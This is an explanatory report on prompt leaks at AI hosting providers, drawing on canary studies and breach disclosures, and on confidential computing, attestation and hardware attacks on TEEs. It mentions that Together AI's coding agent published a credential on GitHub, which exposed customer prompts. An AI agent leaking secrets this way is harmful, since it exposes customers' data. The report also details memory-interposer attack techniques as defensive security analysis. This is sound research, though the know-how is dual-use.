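### Two million planted secrets

A canary is a unique fake secret planted in a prompt. If anyone uses it, someone or something has read the prompt. From July to November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing canaries to widely used AI services. HD Moore, its chief research officer, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

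The canaries in *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) existed nowhere else and included web links, server names, passwords and AWS login keys. The keys worked but belonged to empty accounts, so Dragos could watch anyone who tried them without putting real data at risk.

Dragos found that attackers had broken into at least three model hosts, the earliest in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the fullest account of the largest breach, which involved about 200 AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in a single request to one provider, during a few short windows in late October. The attacker took every request sent in those windows, including some that the provider had rejected before a model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems,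 not reading the model's logs.

The attacker tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and attempted to create new users to keep its access. The keys eventually appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Requests from one rented server used secrets from two of the breached providers, which suggests that one attacker was inside both. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied real customers' requests along with the bait.

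In the two smaller breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. Either the attackers copied them as they arrived, in which case a promise not to store them was no protection, or the providers had stored them despite the flag.

Other people read prompts without breaking in. One marketplace, which Dragos does not name, sends requests to whichever seller offers the lowest price. Some sellers offered cheap models and logged the requests they received. One, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in to Dragos's test servers. The same machine tested several AWS keys.

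One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a different router, whose operator was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify, and a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

### MiniMax and the links in prompts

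Dragos also described a Chinese AI lab whose systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, so the flags gave no visible protection. Reuters identified the lab as MiniMax on 26 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026).

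OpenRouter had already warned paying customers by email, and developers posted the text online. According to 송's report on the email, the links received visits 40 to 130 hours after each request, whether the request went straight to MiniMax or through another host. With one exception, the researchers saw no visits when they sent the same tests to those hosts for other companies' models. That comparison points to MiniMax rather than the intermediate hosts. Three of those hosts, Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake, told OpenRouter that they had been forwarding requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax.

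In an explanation published on 24 November, MiniMax said its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax says it has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. Apart from the visits to the links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that outsiders had obtained prompts or replies.

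Nobody used the AWS keys planted in these prompts, which fits this account because a thief would probably have tried them. The visits also stopped on 22 October, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). MiniMax had told StreamLake that it ran content moderation on its endpoint until that date and then switched on ZDR. A delay of several days shows that MiniMax kept the links, but not that a person read them.

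Two other events are harder to explain. After the visits stopped, someone tried to download private code repositories that only the MiniMax prompts had mentioned. One secret link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent it. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. The News International reports that MiniMax did not comment on either event.

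Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But a stored copy of the link would have been enough, and MiniMax says its security logs contained such copies. Staff investigating Dragos's complaint could have searched the logs for the eight characters and shared the result with colleagues. If so, the episode confirms that MiniMax retained the link but is weaker evidence that it retained the prompt. MiniMax has since deleted the links, which protects customers but also removes evidence an outside investigator could have used to settle the question.

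MiniMax may not have broken a promise of its own. If it switched on ZDR only on 22 October, the companies that sold the earlier requests as ZDR may have promised something MiniMax had not agreed to. In that case, MiniMax was closer to an honest-but-curious operator working under permissive terms.

But opening a link goes beyond watching, because a visit can have effects. If the clinic's agent had included a single-use link to a patient's scan, the link scanner might have used it up before the hospital could open it. MiniMax's security motive makes this easier to excuse, but an honest-but-curious party doesn't act on what it reads.

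### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's address for one model). Some of those endpoints belonged to providers that Dragos had flagged, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. OpenRouter said that it had notified all potentially affected customers and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

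OpenRouter is also adapting the canary method for continuous use, checking network routes for undisclosed forwarding, and requiring validation before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status. These checks are an improvement because OpenRouter had been offering ZDR routes based on promises it could not verify. They may be harder to evade than an outsider's tests, since providers receive OpenRouter's test prompts mixed with ordinary traffic from the same source.

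By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether they are the three that attackers broke into. The removed companies lost a sales channel, but customers who buy from them directly can't act on a warning that doesn't name them. The penalty for failing is therefore smaller than it could be, and deters less.

Together AI disclosed its leak on 21 November in *Security event* (2026). The company had saved samples of customers' prompts in a private online repository for testing. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository on GitHub, and an intruder used it to download the samples. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the samples included five decoy credentials that researchers had planted. Zero data retention (ZDR) could have helped, because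 an intruder can't download a prompt that the host never stored. Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts.

Novita said that a routing error had sent more MiniMax requests to MiniMax's own service than customers intended, and that third parties might have read or stored them. Cornelißen notes that Novita gave no dates. Atlas Cloud stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of three MiniMax models to treat any secret in their prompts as exposed. Phala, which sells hardware-protected hosting, reported that an intruder had taken over an incompletely hardened server and could read requests while they were being processed.

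### The Fireworks breach

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two incidents at Fireworks AI, a model host with more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October, the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. Later that month, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and used it to reach the company's development systems. Fireworks was therefore exposed both as an operator and as a customer of another operator.

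Fireworks says the intruders obtained billing information and, for a limited number of accounts, secrets, datasets and unfinished models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), the company has found no effect on its inference service, which answers prompts. But some customers had given Fireworks access to their own systems.

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) traces what happened to three of them. An attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts never went off. *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that state filings count nearly 7,900 affected people so far. The case also shows that in access records, even those the customer keeps, a thief with a supplier's credentials can look just like the supplier.

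*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the hack exposed AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of customer workspaces at Notion, which makes workplace software. At Cursor, which makes programming tools, a key issued to Fireworks gave access to stored records from coding agents. Those records contained working credentials, which led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace cache. A customer that plans only for intruders who read data can therefore underestimate them, because the stolen text may contain credentials that let them alter other systems.

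### Which kind of operator each case involved

| Case | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The three hosts in the Dragos study | Breached | Intruders copied requests without the hosts' knowledge |
| Marketplace sellers | Curious, then malicious | They logged prompts, and at least one tried the passwords |
| Router with secret forwarding | Probably covert | It sent traffic to an undisclosed party and says it stopped after Dragos found out |
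| Seller adding hidden tokens | Malicious | It altered every prompt |
| MiniMax | Curious, with active steps | It kept links and opened them |
| Together, Phala and Fireworks | Breached | Intruders obtained stored data, live requests or credentials |
| Novita | Malicious in form, by its account a mistake | It sent requests to a party that should not have had them |

The Novita row shows that the formal terms fit ordinary failures poorly. In cryptography, any departure from the protocol counts as malicious, even a configuration error. An error exposes the clinic's notes as much as deliberate misconduct does, but the clinic can reasonably expect a company to fix an error, while a dishonest company may only hide its conduct better.

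None of the large clouds appears in the table, but that isn't strong evidence that they are safer. Dragos could expose only those who used the data they read. Its results also include one large US provider that was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

### What canaries miss

A canary works only if someone uses the planted secret. An employee who reads a cardiology note out of curiosity has no reason to try an AWS key in the same prompt. A company that trains a model on stored replies, or an intelligence agency that copies them, may also never use a canary. The clinic could plant a secret that resembles the data it wants to protect, such as an invented patient with a phone number that appears nowhere else. A call to that number would show that someone had read the record, but someone could also read it without calling.

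Short breaches are also easy to miss. Suppose an intruder copies all of a host's traffic for one hour in a 30-day month and tries one in ten of the keys it finds. The chance that it copies a canary sent at a random time is 1 in 720, and the chance that it both copies the canary and tries the key is 1 in 7,200. The clinic would need about 21,600 canaries that month for a 95% chance of an alarm. With one in each of its roughly 1,640 monthly requests, the chance would be about 20%. Routers and research teams are therefore much better placed than a single clinic to run such tests.

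When someone uses a planted key, the prompt has leaked, but if it passed through four companies, any of them could be responsible. Dragos narrowed down the source by sending each key in the largest breach to only one provider, and the tests of MiniMax compared several routes and models. Link visits are more ambiguous than key use because security software opens links automatically. Now that Dragos has published its method, a careful thief may ignore AWS keys or sell them to someone else to try.

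Canaries are even less useful for detecting tampering. A host can swap the clinic's model for a cheaper one, or a gateway can let notes out without approval, without anyone using a planted password. Dragos found the seller with the hidden tokens by tracing routes, not because anyone used a secret. The clinic could fill its prompts with canaries for a year, get no alerts, and still not know whether its approval rule had been switched on.

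## Hardware isolation and remote attestation

The clinic can use a planted password to detect that somebody read a prompt, but only after the notes have leaked. Confidential computing is meant to stop the host from reading them. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the hardware isolates from the host, and customers can use remote attestation to check the code inside before sending anything.

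The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry group behind the technology, has the modest goal of reducing the platform operator's access until an attack is no longer "economically or logically viable" (quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic). In the earlier calculation of when cheating is worthwhile, isolation increases the resources that cheating requires, and attestation exposes one form of cheating, which is running software other than what the operator promised.

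Suppose the clinic moves its model to a host with this protection. The host still owns the building, the machines and the hypervisor, but each part of the mechanism removes some of its other powers.

### Isolating memory from the hypervisor

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP both protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software can run inside with few changes. When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor creates an encryption key for it and keeps that key inside the chip. A circuit encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. A hypervisor that dumps the virtual machine's memory gets only ciphertext.

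Encryption alone does not stop tampering. The hypervisor normally decides which part of physical memory a virtual machine uses, so it could save an encrypted block and put it back later without knowing the key. AMD's processors therefore keep a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory and where the block belongs, and stop the hypervisor from writing to a protected machine's blocks. On Intel's processors, the hypervisor has to go through a small program supplied by Intel to change a protected machine's memory layout. Both designs also hide the contents of the processor's registers from the hypervisor whenever control passes back to it.

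The host can no longer read the cardiology notes out of memory, or change "penicillin" to "none" while the model is working on them. Copying the virtual machine doesn't help the host either, because the key that decrypts the machine's memory stays in the original processor. The host still decides when the machine runs. It also controls the disk and the network, so anything the protected software sends there needs separate encryption.

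### Extending the protection to the GPU

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) points out that protecting the main processor is not enough for a language model, because the model does most of its arithmetic on GPUs. A GPU is a separate device, and without further protection the prompts and weights would cross the connection to it in readable form.

*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré), a paper on a Stanford experiment with private chat, describes NVIDIA's H100 as the first GPU to support confidential computing. The protected virtual machine and the GPU agree on a key, and the virtual machine encrypts everything it sends to the GPU, including the commands that start each calculation. The GPU decrypts the data inside its own isolated memory. It also has to disable debugging tools and performance counters, since an operator could use them to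 work out what the chip is processing.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two other arrangements. In one, only the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) can decrypt the data. Software on the main processor passes along ciphertext it cannot read, so there is less software to trust. In the other, the accelerator has no confidential mode, and the hardware ensures only that nothing except the protected virtual machine can reach it. The data crosses the connection unencrypted, so this arrangement "is not airtight". The guide does not cover the links between accelerators, which matter for the largest models because they don't fit on one chip.

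### Measuring the software

Isolation alone protects any program the host loads, even a malicious one. For example, the host could load an inference server (the program that runs the model) that saves a copy of every prompt. The customer therefore needs to know what the host loaded.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the loaded code and configuration. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. Protected machines usually start in stages, with firmware loading an operating system, which loads the inference server. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the result to a running total:

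M₁ = H(M₀ ‖ H(c))

Here M₀ is the previous total, c is the new component, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can extend the total but cannot set it to a chosen value. If the host adds one line of code to the inference server, H(c) changes, and so does every later total. The altered server cannot restore the old total after it starts, because that would require finding an input that produces a particular hash.

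The measurement may not identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader inside the protected area, so that the same program can run different models. Two machines with the same loader and different weights could then have identical measurements, so a service could offer excellent secrecy without proving which model is answering. To prove that the clinic is getting the model it pays for, the loader would also have to hash the weights and include that hash in what the hardware signs. It would have to do the same for the system prompt and the filter settings to prove which ones are in use.

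### The signed statement and the client's check

The processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to a secret placed in the chip during manufacture. The chip maker publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. The signed statement, or attestation, also covers the firmware version, whether debugging is on, and a short field that the protected software can fill in. That field normally holds a hash of a new public key and a random number chosen by the client.

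The client has several things to check, because each one prevents a different deception by the host.

| What the client checks | What the host could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| The signature leads back to the chip maker | Imitate a TEE in ordinary software |
| The measurement matches a published release | Load a server that also saves prompts |
| The random number is the one the client just sent | Replay an old attestation |
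| The statement contains the public key that the client will use | Show one machine's genuine attestation and decrypt the prompt on another |
| Debugging is off | Read the protected memory with debugging tools |
| The firmware is recent enough | Use a version with a known flaw |

Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, originally did not include a fresh random number in its attestations. Trail of Bits, a security company that reviewed the system, found that someone who physically extracted a key from one machine could therefore have kept using that machine's old attestation. Meta fixed the problem.

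Biderman and colleagues' client requests attestations from both the processor and the GPU. After checking them, it encrypts its messages so that only the protected environment can decrypt them, and the host's network equipment carries the ciphertext. The host can then no longer replace the inference server, without detection, with one that keeps prompts, provided the client actually checks the attestations.

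If the clinic's staff use a web page that the operator supplies, the operator can supply one that skips the attestation check and still displays a padlock. On a managed agent platform, the software that calls the model also belongs to the platform, so the platform would be checking itself. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an encrypted version of the Canadian AI company's hosting service, includes the customer's client environment in its trusted computing base. The clinic would have to run the checking software on its own computers and have someone maintain it.

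Few clinics could evaluate raw attestations themselves. Cohere uses Intel Trust Authority, an online service that compares each attestation with the expected values and issues a signed result, which the protected machine sends to the client. The client must therefore also rely on this service to work correctly. Cohere says that customers can verify the service as well.

An attestation check at start-up doesn't show that the same machine is answering an hour later. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, quotes a Cohere director who says that every inference returns an attestation report, but finds it unclear whether verification happens on every request or only when the machine starts. A client can reduce this risk by tying its encryption key to the attestation, because another machine would lack the key needed to decrypt later messages.

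### Releasing keys only after the check

The clinic checks the attestation and sends its prompt in the same step, encrypting the notes with the public key in the attestation. Only the protected machine holds the matching private key. Protecting weights takes more steps because the machine has to obtain a key every time it starts.

The developer encrypts the weights and can keep them in the host's ordinary storage. When a protected machine starts, it creates a new key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. A key management service compares the attestation with the developer's list of approved measurements. If they match, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the machine's public key and sends it. The machine recovers the key and decrypts the weights in protected memory. In Red Hat's version, both sides have to pass an attestation check first, and the software image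 also arrives encrypted.

Unlike RAND's limit on outgoing data, this also protects the weights from the host, which can copy the file but gets only ciphertext. A thief might keep the ciphertext in the hope of getting the key later, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic still count its theft as a risk.

The protection depends heavily on who runs the key management service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for it:

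- The host's own key service is the easiest to use and often recognises attestations already. But the host could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. An intruder in the developer's cloud account could do the same by editing the access policy.
- A service on the developer's own machines removes the host's control, but the developer has to build it securely, including the code that checks attestations.
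- A service inside the TEE keeps the key from ever leaving protected memory. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this option. It is difficult to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own.

The first option can undo much of the benefit of confidential computing, because the host would hold the key to the stored copy of the model even though strong hardware protection surrounds the running one. For especially dangerous models, the guide suggests keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

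Developers also need to prune the list of approved measurements regularly. If a developer replaces a flawed release but leaves it on the list, the host can start that release, exploit the flaw and take the decrypted weights. The attestation would be genuine because the machine would be running a release that is still on the list.

### Published code and reproducible builds

A measurement is usually a string of 64 or 96 hexadecimal characters. If it matches the string on the operator's website, the machine is running the code the operator intended, which may copy every prompt. The clinic can learn from the match how its notes are handled only if somebody it trusts has read the source code.

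However, the machine runs a binary compiled from the source code, and the measurement covers that binary. An operator could publish harmless source code and compile a slightly different version. Reproducible builds make this substitution detectable, because anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same bytes. An auditor can then build the program, hash the result and compare it with the attestation.

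Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a timestamp inside a file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the requirement covers the whole process, which can include compiling the program, assembling it into a container (a package with everything the program needs) and packaging the container for the TEE. If full reproducibility is impractical, auditors can examine the binary directly or rely on one that an independent group has built and checked. Letting a single interested party control the build defeats the purpose, because the developer cannot be sure that the host's build protects the weights, nor can the clinic be sure that the developer's build protects the notes.

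Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's Private Processing and rated its lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem, because changing a single instruction could be enough to add a backdoor. Meta has made some progress since, but at the end of 2025 neither its builds nor Apple's were fully reproducible.

Even a fully reproducible program can be too large to inspect properly. An inference server depends on an operating system, a programming language and several large libraries, and a flaw in any of them could expose the prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise starting with an empty container and adding only what the program needs. The hardware vendors and cloud platform also supply closed-source firmware. Cohere says attestation can show that this firmware is genuine and of a known version, but that outsiders cannot audit it as they can Cohere's own code.

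### A public record of releases

Operators update their software often, so a client usually accepts any measurement on a list of approved releases. If the operator controls the list privately, it can approve a version that saves prompts, pass every attestation while running it for an afternoon, and then remove it from the list.

A public log doesn't stop an operator from releasing a malicious version, but it makes doing so risky because the evidence stays public. The operator records each release in the log, which it cannot later edit unnoticed, and clients refuse any machine whose measurement is missing from it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how such logs can also store attestations, so that auditors can check later what ran on a particular day.

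On an ordinary platform, an operator under a legal order to change the software for one customer could comply without leaving a trace. With a public log, clients would accept the changed version only if the operator also published its measurement. A gag order could forbid the operator from explaining the entry, but researchers who checked the log would still see a release whose hash did not match any published source. The log helps little if the operator can keep the code behind the hash secret.

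### Preventing the host from steering a chosen user

An operator that cannot change all its machines may still be able to compromise one, perhaps by attaching equipment to it. The damage depends on whether the operator can route a chosen customer's requests to that machine.

Suppose a service has 1,000 machines and the operator has compromised one. If requests go to machines at random, a clinic's request containing a particular patient's letter has a 0.1% chance of reaching the compromised machine. If the operator can steer the clinic's traffic, the chance is 100%. Without steering, the operator would have to compromise 500 machines to have a 50% chance of receiving that letter. Random assignment protects the clinic less over time, because a clinic that makes 20,000 requests a year would still send about 20 of them to the compromised machine.

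Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, to prevent anyone from steering a particular person's requests to a compromised machine. The device encrypts each request for a limited set of machines whose attestations it has checked. An outside relay hides the device's network address, as in Oblivious HTTP, so the component that proposes this set does not know who is asking, and Apple cannot easily single out one person.

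A malicious server could defeat the relay by giving one user a unique public key and then recognising that user by it, even though the relay has removed the user's address. Trail of Bits found that Private Processing was vulnerable to this attack. To counter it, Apple publishes the keys in its log, where a key meant for one person would stand out.

Business services usually cannot offer the same protection. Cohere gives each customer a dedicated deployment, which keeps other customers off the machine. But whoever runs the infrastructure then knows which machine handles the clinic's requests, so an attacker who can break only one machine would know which one to choose.

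### How the private inference designs differ

Several companies have built or announced services on these principles, but they publish very different amounts of evidence.

| Design | Protected hardware | What outsiders can check | Who the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute (2024) | Apple's own chips | Logged releases, published software images and some source code | Apple as chip designer, software author and operator, and the relay companies not to collude with it |
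| Google Private AI Compute (2025) | Google's own AI chips, with protected processors | A summary of an outside audit, with no source code at the end of 2025 | Google |
| Meta's Private Processing (2025) | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Logged fingerprints of releases and two outside audits | AMD, NVIDIA, the relay company and whoever builds Meta's software |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design (2025) | Several options | The design guide, since this is not a service | Depends on who builds the software and who holds the keys |
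| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault (2026) | Intel or AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Attestations, and code that Cohere describes as open source | The chip makers, Intel's checking service and the cloud's closed firmware |
| OpenAI's Private Inference (2026) | Attested confidential environments | Limited to a small test so far | Hard to judge before a wider release |

When a chip maker also runs the service, its signature is not independent evidence. An AMD signature on a Meta server comes from a company that has no part in running WhatsApp, so forging one would normally require AMD's help or a flaw in its chips. Apple and Google sign for hardware they designed themselves. NCC Group audited Google's design and concluded that it gives users strong protection against insiders unless Google as a whole organisation decides to expose their data. That protection helps if the clinic is worried about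 a bribed engineer, but it does not help much against a company acting under a court order.

Apple has the same conflict of interest but lets outsiders check more. Researchers can download the software that its servers run and examine it on their own computers, and Apple's devices reject servers whose software is not in the public log. Apple could in principle make a chip that signs false measurements, and outsiders could not easily detect it, but corrupting the hardware would involve more people and more risk than changing a program.

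*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open design for ordinary commercial hardware. It argues that other companies cannot adopt Apple's and Google's systems, because these depend on proprietary hardware and closed ecosystems. It also finds weaknesses in each existing design. An open design would let a small host offer similar protection without making its own chips, but the host's customers would still depend on the chipmakers.

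Pattern Labs and Anthropic's guide distinguishes protecting data from protecting weights, and a service can provide either one without the other. In one design, the client's encrypted connection ends at the service provider, which decrypts the prompt and forwards it to the protected machine. This protects the weights from the host but leaves the prompts exposed. A clinic considering a service advertised as running on "confidential computing" should therefore find out where its encrypted connection ends.

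Cohere's connection ends inside the TEE, where the protected machine generates the keys that the customer's software uses to encrypt each request. Cohere therefore lists both itself and the cloud provider among the parties that customers need not trust. Kerner reported at the launch on 16 September that Cohere planned to open-source its full serving stack so that auditors could confirm that it does not log or export data. Cohere's documentation already describes the build process and the programs inside the protected machine as open source. Until customers can rebuild the exact release in use, they must partly take Cohere's word that it cannot read their prompts.

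Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August on OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which checks related requests for patterns of misuse while keeping OpenAI's promise of zero data retention. Customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI has also published a white paper on the system. In September it introduced a broader privacy programme, and on 25 November it announced tests of Private Inference, in which prompts and replies stay encrypted outside isolated hardware. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small group of business customers is taking part and that OpenAI has given no date for general availability. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) adds that the product is at the alpha stage and has no published price.

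A safety monitor deliberately lets some information out of the protected system. According to OpenAI, customers receive the full alerts, while OpenAI sees only each alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more. With ten categories and three levels of severity, for example, each alert would carry less than five bits of information, far too little to reveal a patient's notes. But whoever defines the categories decides what the alerts disclose about each prompt. If the operator could quietly add a category for "mentions a heart condition", the alerts would show which prompts mention one. The definitions therefore need the same measurement and public record as the rest of the code.

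Zero data retention also has an exception for illegal images. OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* explains that the law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and that it retains flagged images for manual review. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, disputes the idea that safety always requires broad access to user data and argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards. This is plausible for automated checks, but it is harder to see how a human reviewer could recognize a false alarm without seeing any of the text.

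Anthropic has so far taken a different route for its business customers. 凤凰网 reports that under the plan Anthropic announced in September, customers keep their stored data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and receive automated warnings that Anthropic's staff do not review. This gives customers control of the stored copy, but does not by itself hide a prompt from the machine that runs the model, which is the purpose of a TEE.

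### Measured slowdowns

Confidential computing is much faster than computing on encrypted data because the model works on decrypted data inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), at nearly normal speed. Most of the overhead comes from transferring data or commands between the CPU and the GPU.

Biderman and colleagues measured this slowdown on an H100 in 2025, using models with 3 billion, 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Hosts usually process requests in batches to use the GPU more efficiently. In batches of 4 to 16 requests, which the researchers consider typical of online chat, the smallest model ran about 28.5% slower and the 8-billion-parameter model about 4.6% slower. Averaged across all batch sizes, the service handled 22% fewer requests per second with the smallest model and 0.3% fewer with the largest. Larger models slow down less because they spend a smaller share of their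 time waiting for data transfers and more of it calculating.

A host with 1,000 GPUs would need about 282 more to replace the capacity lost with the smallest model, but only about three more with the largest. Cohere charged nothing extra for the protected version of its service at launch, which is consistent with the lower figure.

These results probably understate the slowdown on a busy commercial host, for two reasons. First, the slowdown grew significantly in batches of 32 or more. The researchers regard such batches as unusual for chat, but a host with many customers has good reason to use them. Second, the experiment used a single GPU, while a leading model runs across many, and protecting the links between them could add work that the experiment did not measure.

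The clinic would notice the initial attestation more than the encryption. Attesting the processor and the GPU took two to six seconds at the start of each chat, partly because the software had to contact verification services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA. An agent that makes 30 model calls in one session has this delay only once. If it opened a new session for every call, attestation would add one to three minutes.

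The experiment also illustrates how hard it is to remove the cloud provider from the trusted computing base. It ran on Microsoft Azure, whose protected virtual machines contained closed-source code. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstration therefore required trust in Azure, even though their threat model excluded the cloud provider.

### What the vendors exclude

Chip makers and hosts acknowledge that a TEE does not prevent some attacks. NVIDIA lists threats to availability, malicious or careless code inside the TEE, dishonest key administrators, side channels and physical attacks.

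The operator can still stop the service. NVIDIA notes, for example, that when protected software runs in containers, the platform's operator can delete the container or refuse to schedule it.

Isolation keeps outsiders from reading a program's data, but it does not stop the program itself from sending that data out. NVIDIA's threat model excludes malicious software images supplied by the model's provider, vulnerable inference code and applications that log their own prompts. Attestation would correctly identify the software in all three cases, but it would not show that the software is safe. For sensitive work, NVIDIA suggests that the parties may still need source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds.

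Private inference leaves a further gap for agents, because it protects the text only while the model processes it. If the platform's gateway stays outside the TEE, the clinic depends on the platform to enforce its approval rule as much as it did before.

A dishonest key administrator can get a key released to an altered program without exploiting a hardware flaw. The administrator adds the program's measurement to the approved list, the processor correctly reports that the program is running, and the key service releases the key. NVIDIA tries to limit this risk by separating the people who release keys from the people who run the machines. The separation gives little protection if both groups work for the same company and answer to the same manager.

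Side channels are indirect leaks, such as the time a calculation takes or a program's pattern of memory use. The host is well placed to observe them because it controls scheduling. Cohere lists side channels as a remaining risk, along with the sizes and timing of encrypted messages and the name of the model the customer calls.

Cohere also excludes attacks that need deep physical access, such as measuring a chip's power use or probing its circuits. This limit is reasonable for a customer worried about another tenant or a remote intruder, but it leaves out attacks that a malicious cloud operator could carry out on machines in its own building.

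## How hardware-protected services have been broken

Researchers and intruders have broken hardware-protected services since 2025 with attacks that differ most in the access they need. Some require a few minutes of physical access to the server. Others require administrative control of the host, a position on the network between client and server, or only a mistake by the company that set up the service. A cloud operator owns the building, runs the hypervisor and controls the network, so none of these requirements is a serious obstacle.

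### Reading and rewinding encrypted memory

Four attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module, where it can observe or alter the traffic. The processor encrypts that traffic, but the method it uses for large server memories has a weakness. To store data P at address a under the key K, it writes

C = E(K, a, P)

Nothing in this formula changes over time, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

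An observer can use this property to build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings. Suppose one block of memory records whether a clinician has approved a letter, and can hold only "yes" or "no". The observer sees one of two ciphertexts, and once they learn what one means, they can read the field from then on. Sentences in cardiology notes have too many possible values for this to work directly. But a processor computes a digital signature in many small steps, and some intermediate values have few possibilities, so an observer may be able to use them to recover the signing key.

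Intel (2025) describes WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, as a dictionary attack of this kind. It targets SGX, an older Intel design that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. A team from the same universities then built TEE.fail, which reads DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack used equipment costing under $1,000 and extracted secrets from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, even with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature.

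Deterministic encryption also lacks freshness, meaning that the processor cannot tell whether data is current. A block written an hour ago still decrypts properly because the encryption included no date or counter. An attacker can therefore roll back the working memory of a protected machine, much as a platform could restore an old copy of an agent's history.

Battering RAM does this on DDR4, the previous type of memory, with a $50 board. The board behaves normally during the server's start-up checks and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to The Hacker News (2025). Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that the researchers also defeated AMD's attestation by recording the encrypted hash of a legitimate virtual machine and replaying it while a malicious one was starting. AMD's security processor, which manages this protection,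 then attested that the malicious machine was genuine.

Keysight wrote on 22 October 2025 that WireTap and Battering RAM did not directly apply to DDR5 or TDX. AMD published its response to TEE.fail six days later. TEE.fail only observed memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down to do so. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) went further, using a board that works at full DDR5 speed and makes the memory discard chosen writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new.

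On Intel TDX, the researchers used this technique to switch another customer's protected machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The attacker can then restore the original data, leaving the victim's attestation unchanged. The researchers also started a malicious virtual machine of their own and overwrote its measurement with that of a trusted one, and the processor signed the false measurement. An optional TDX mode with stronger integrity checks blocks the attack on another customer's machine, but not the forged measurement.

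| Attack | Equipment | Guarantee lost | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | $50, DDR4 | Secrecy and integrity on SGX and SEV-SNP, and AMD attestation | Out of scope, though Intel recommends a stronger integrity mode on newer chips |
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000, DDR4 | Secrecy on SGX, including attestation keys | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000, DDR5 | Secrecy on TDX and SEV-SNP, including attestation keys | AMD plans no fix |
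| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts, DDR5 | Secrecy, integrity and attestation on TDX, and integrity on SEV-SNP | Disclosed in coordination with Intel and AMD |

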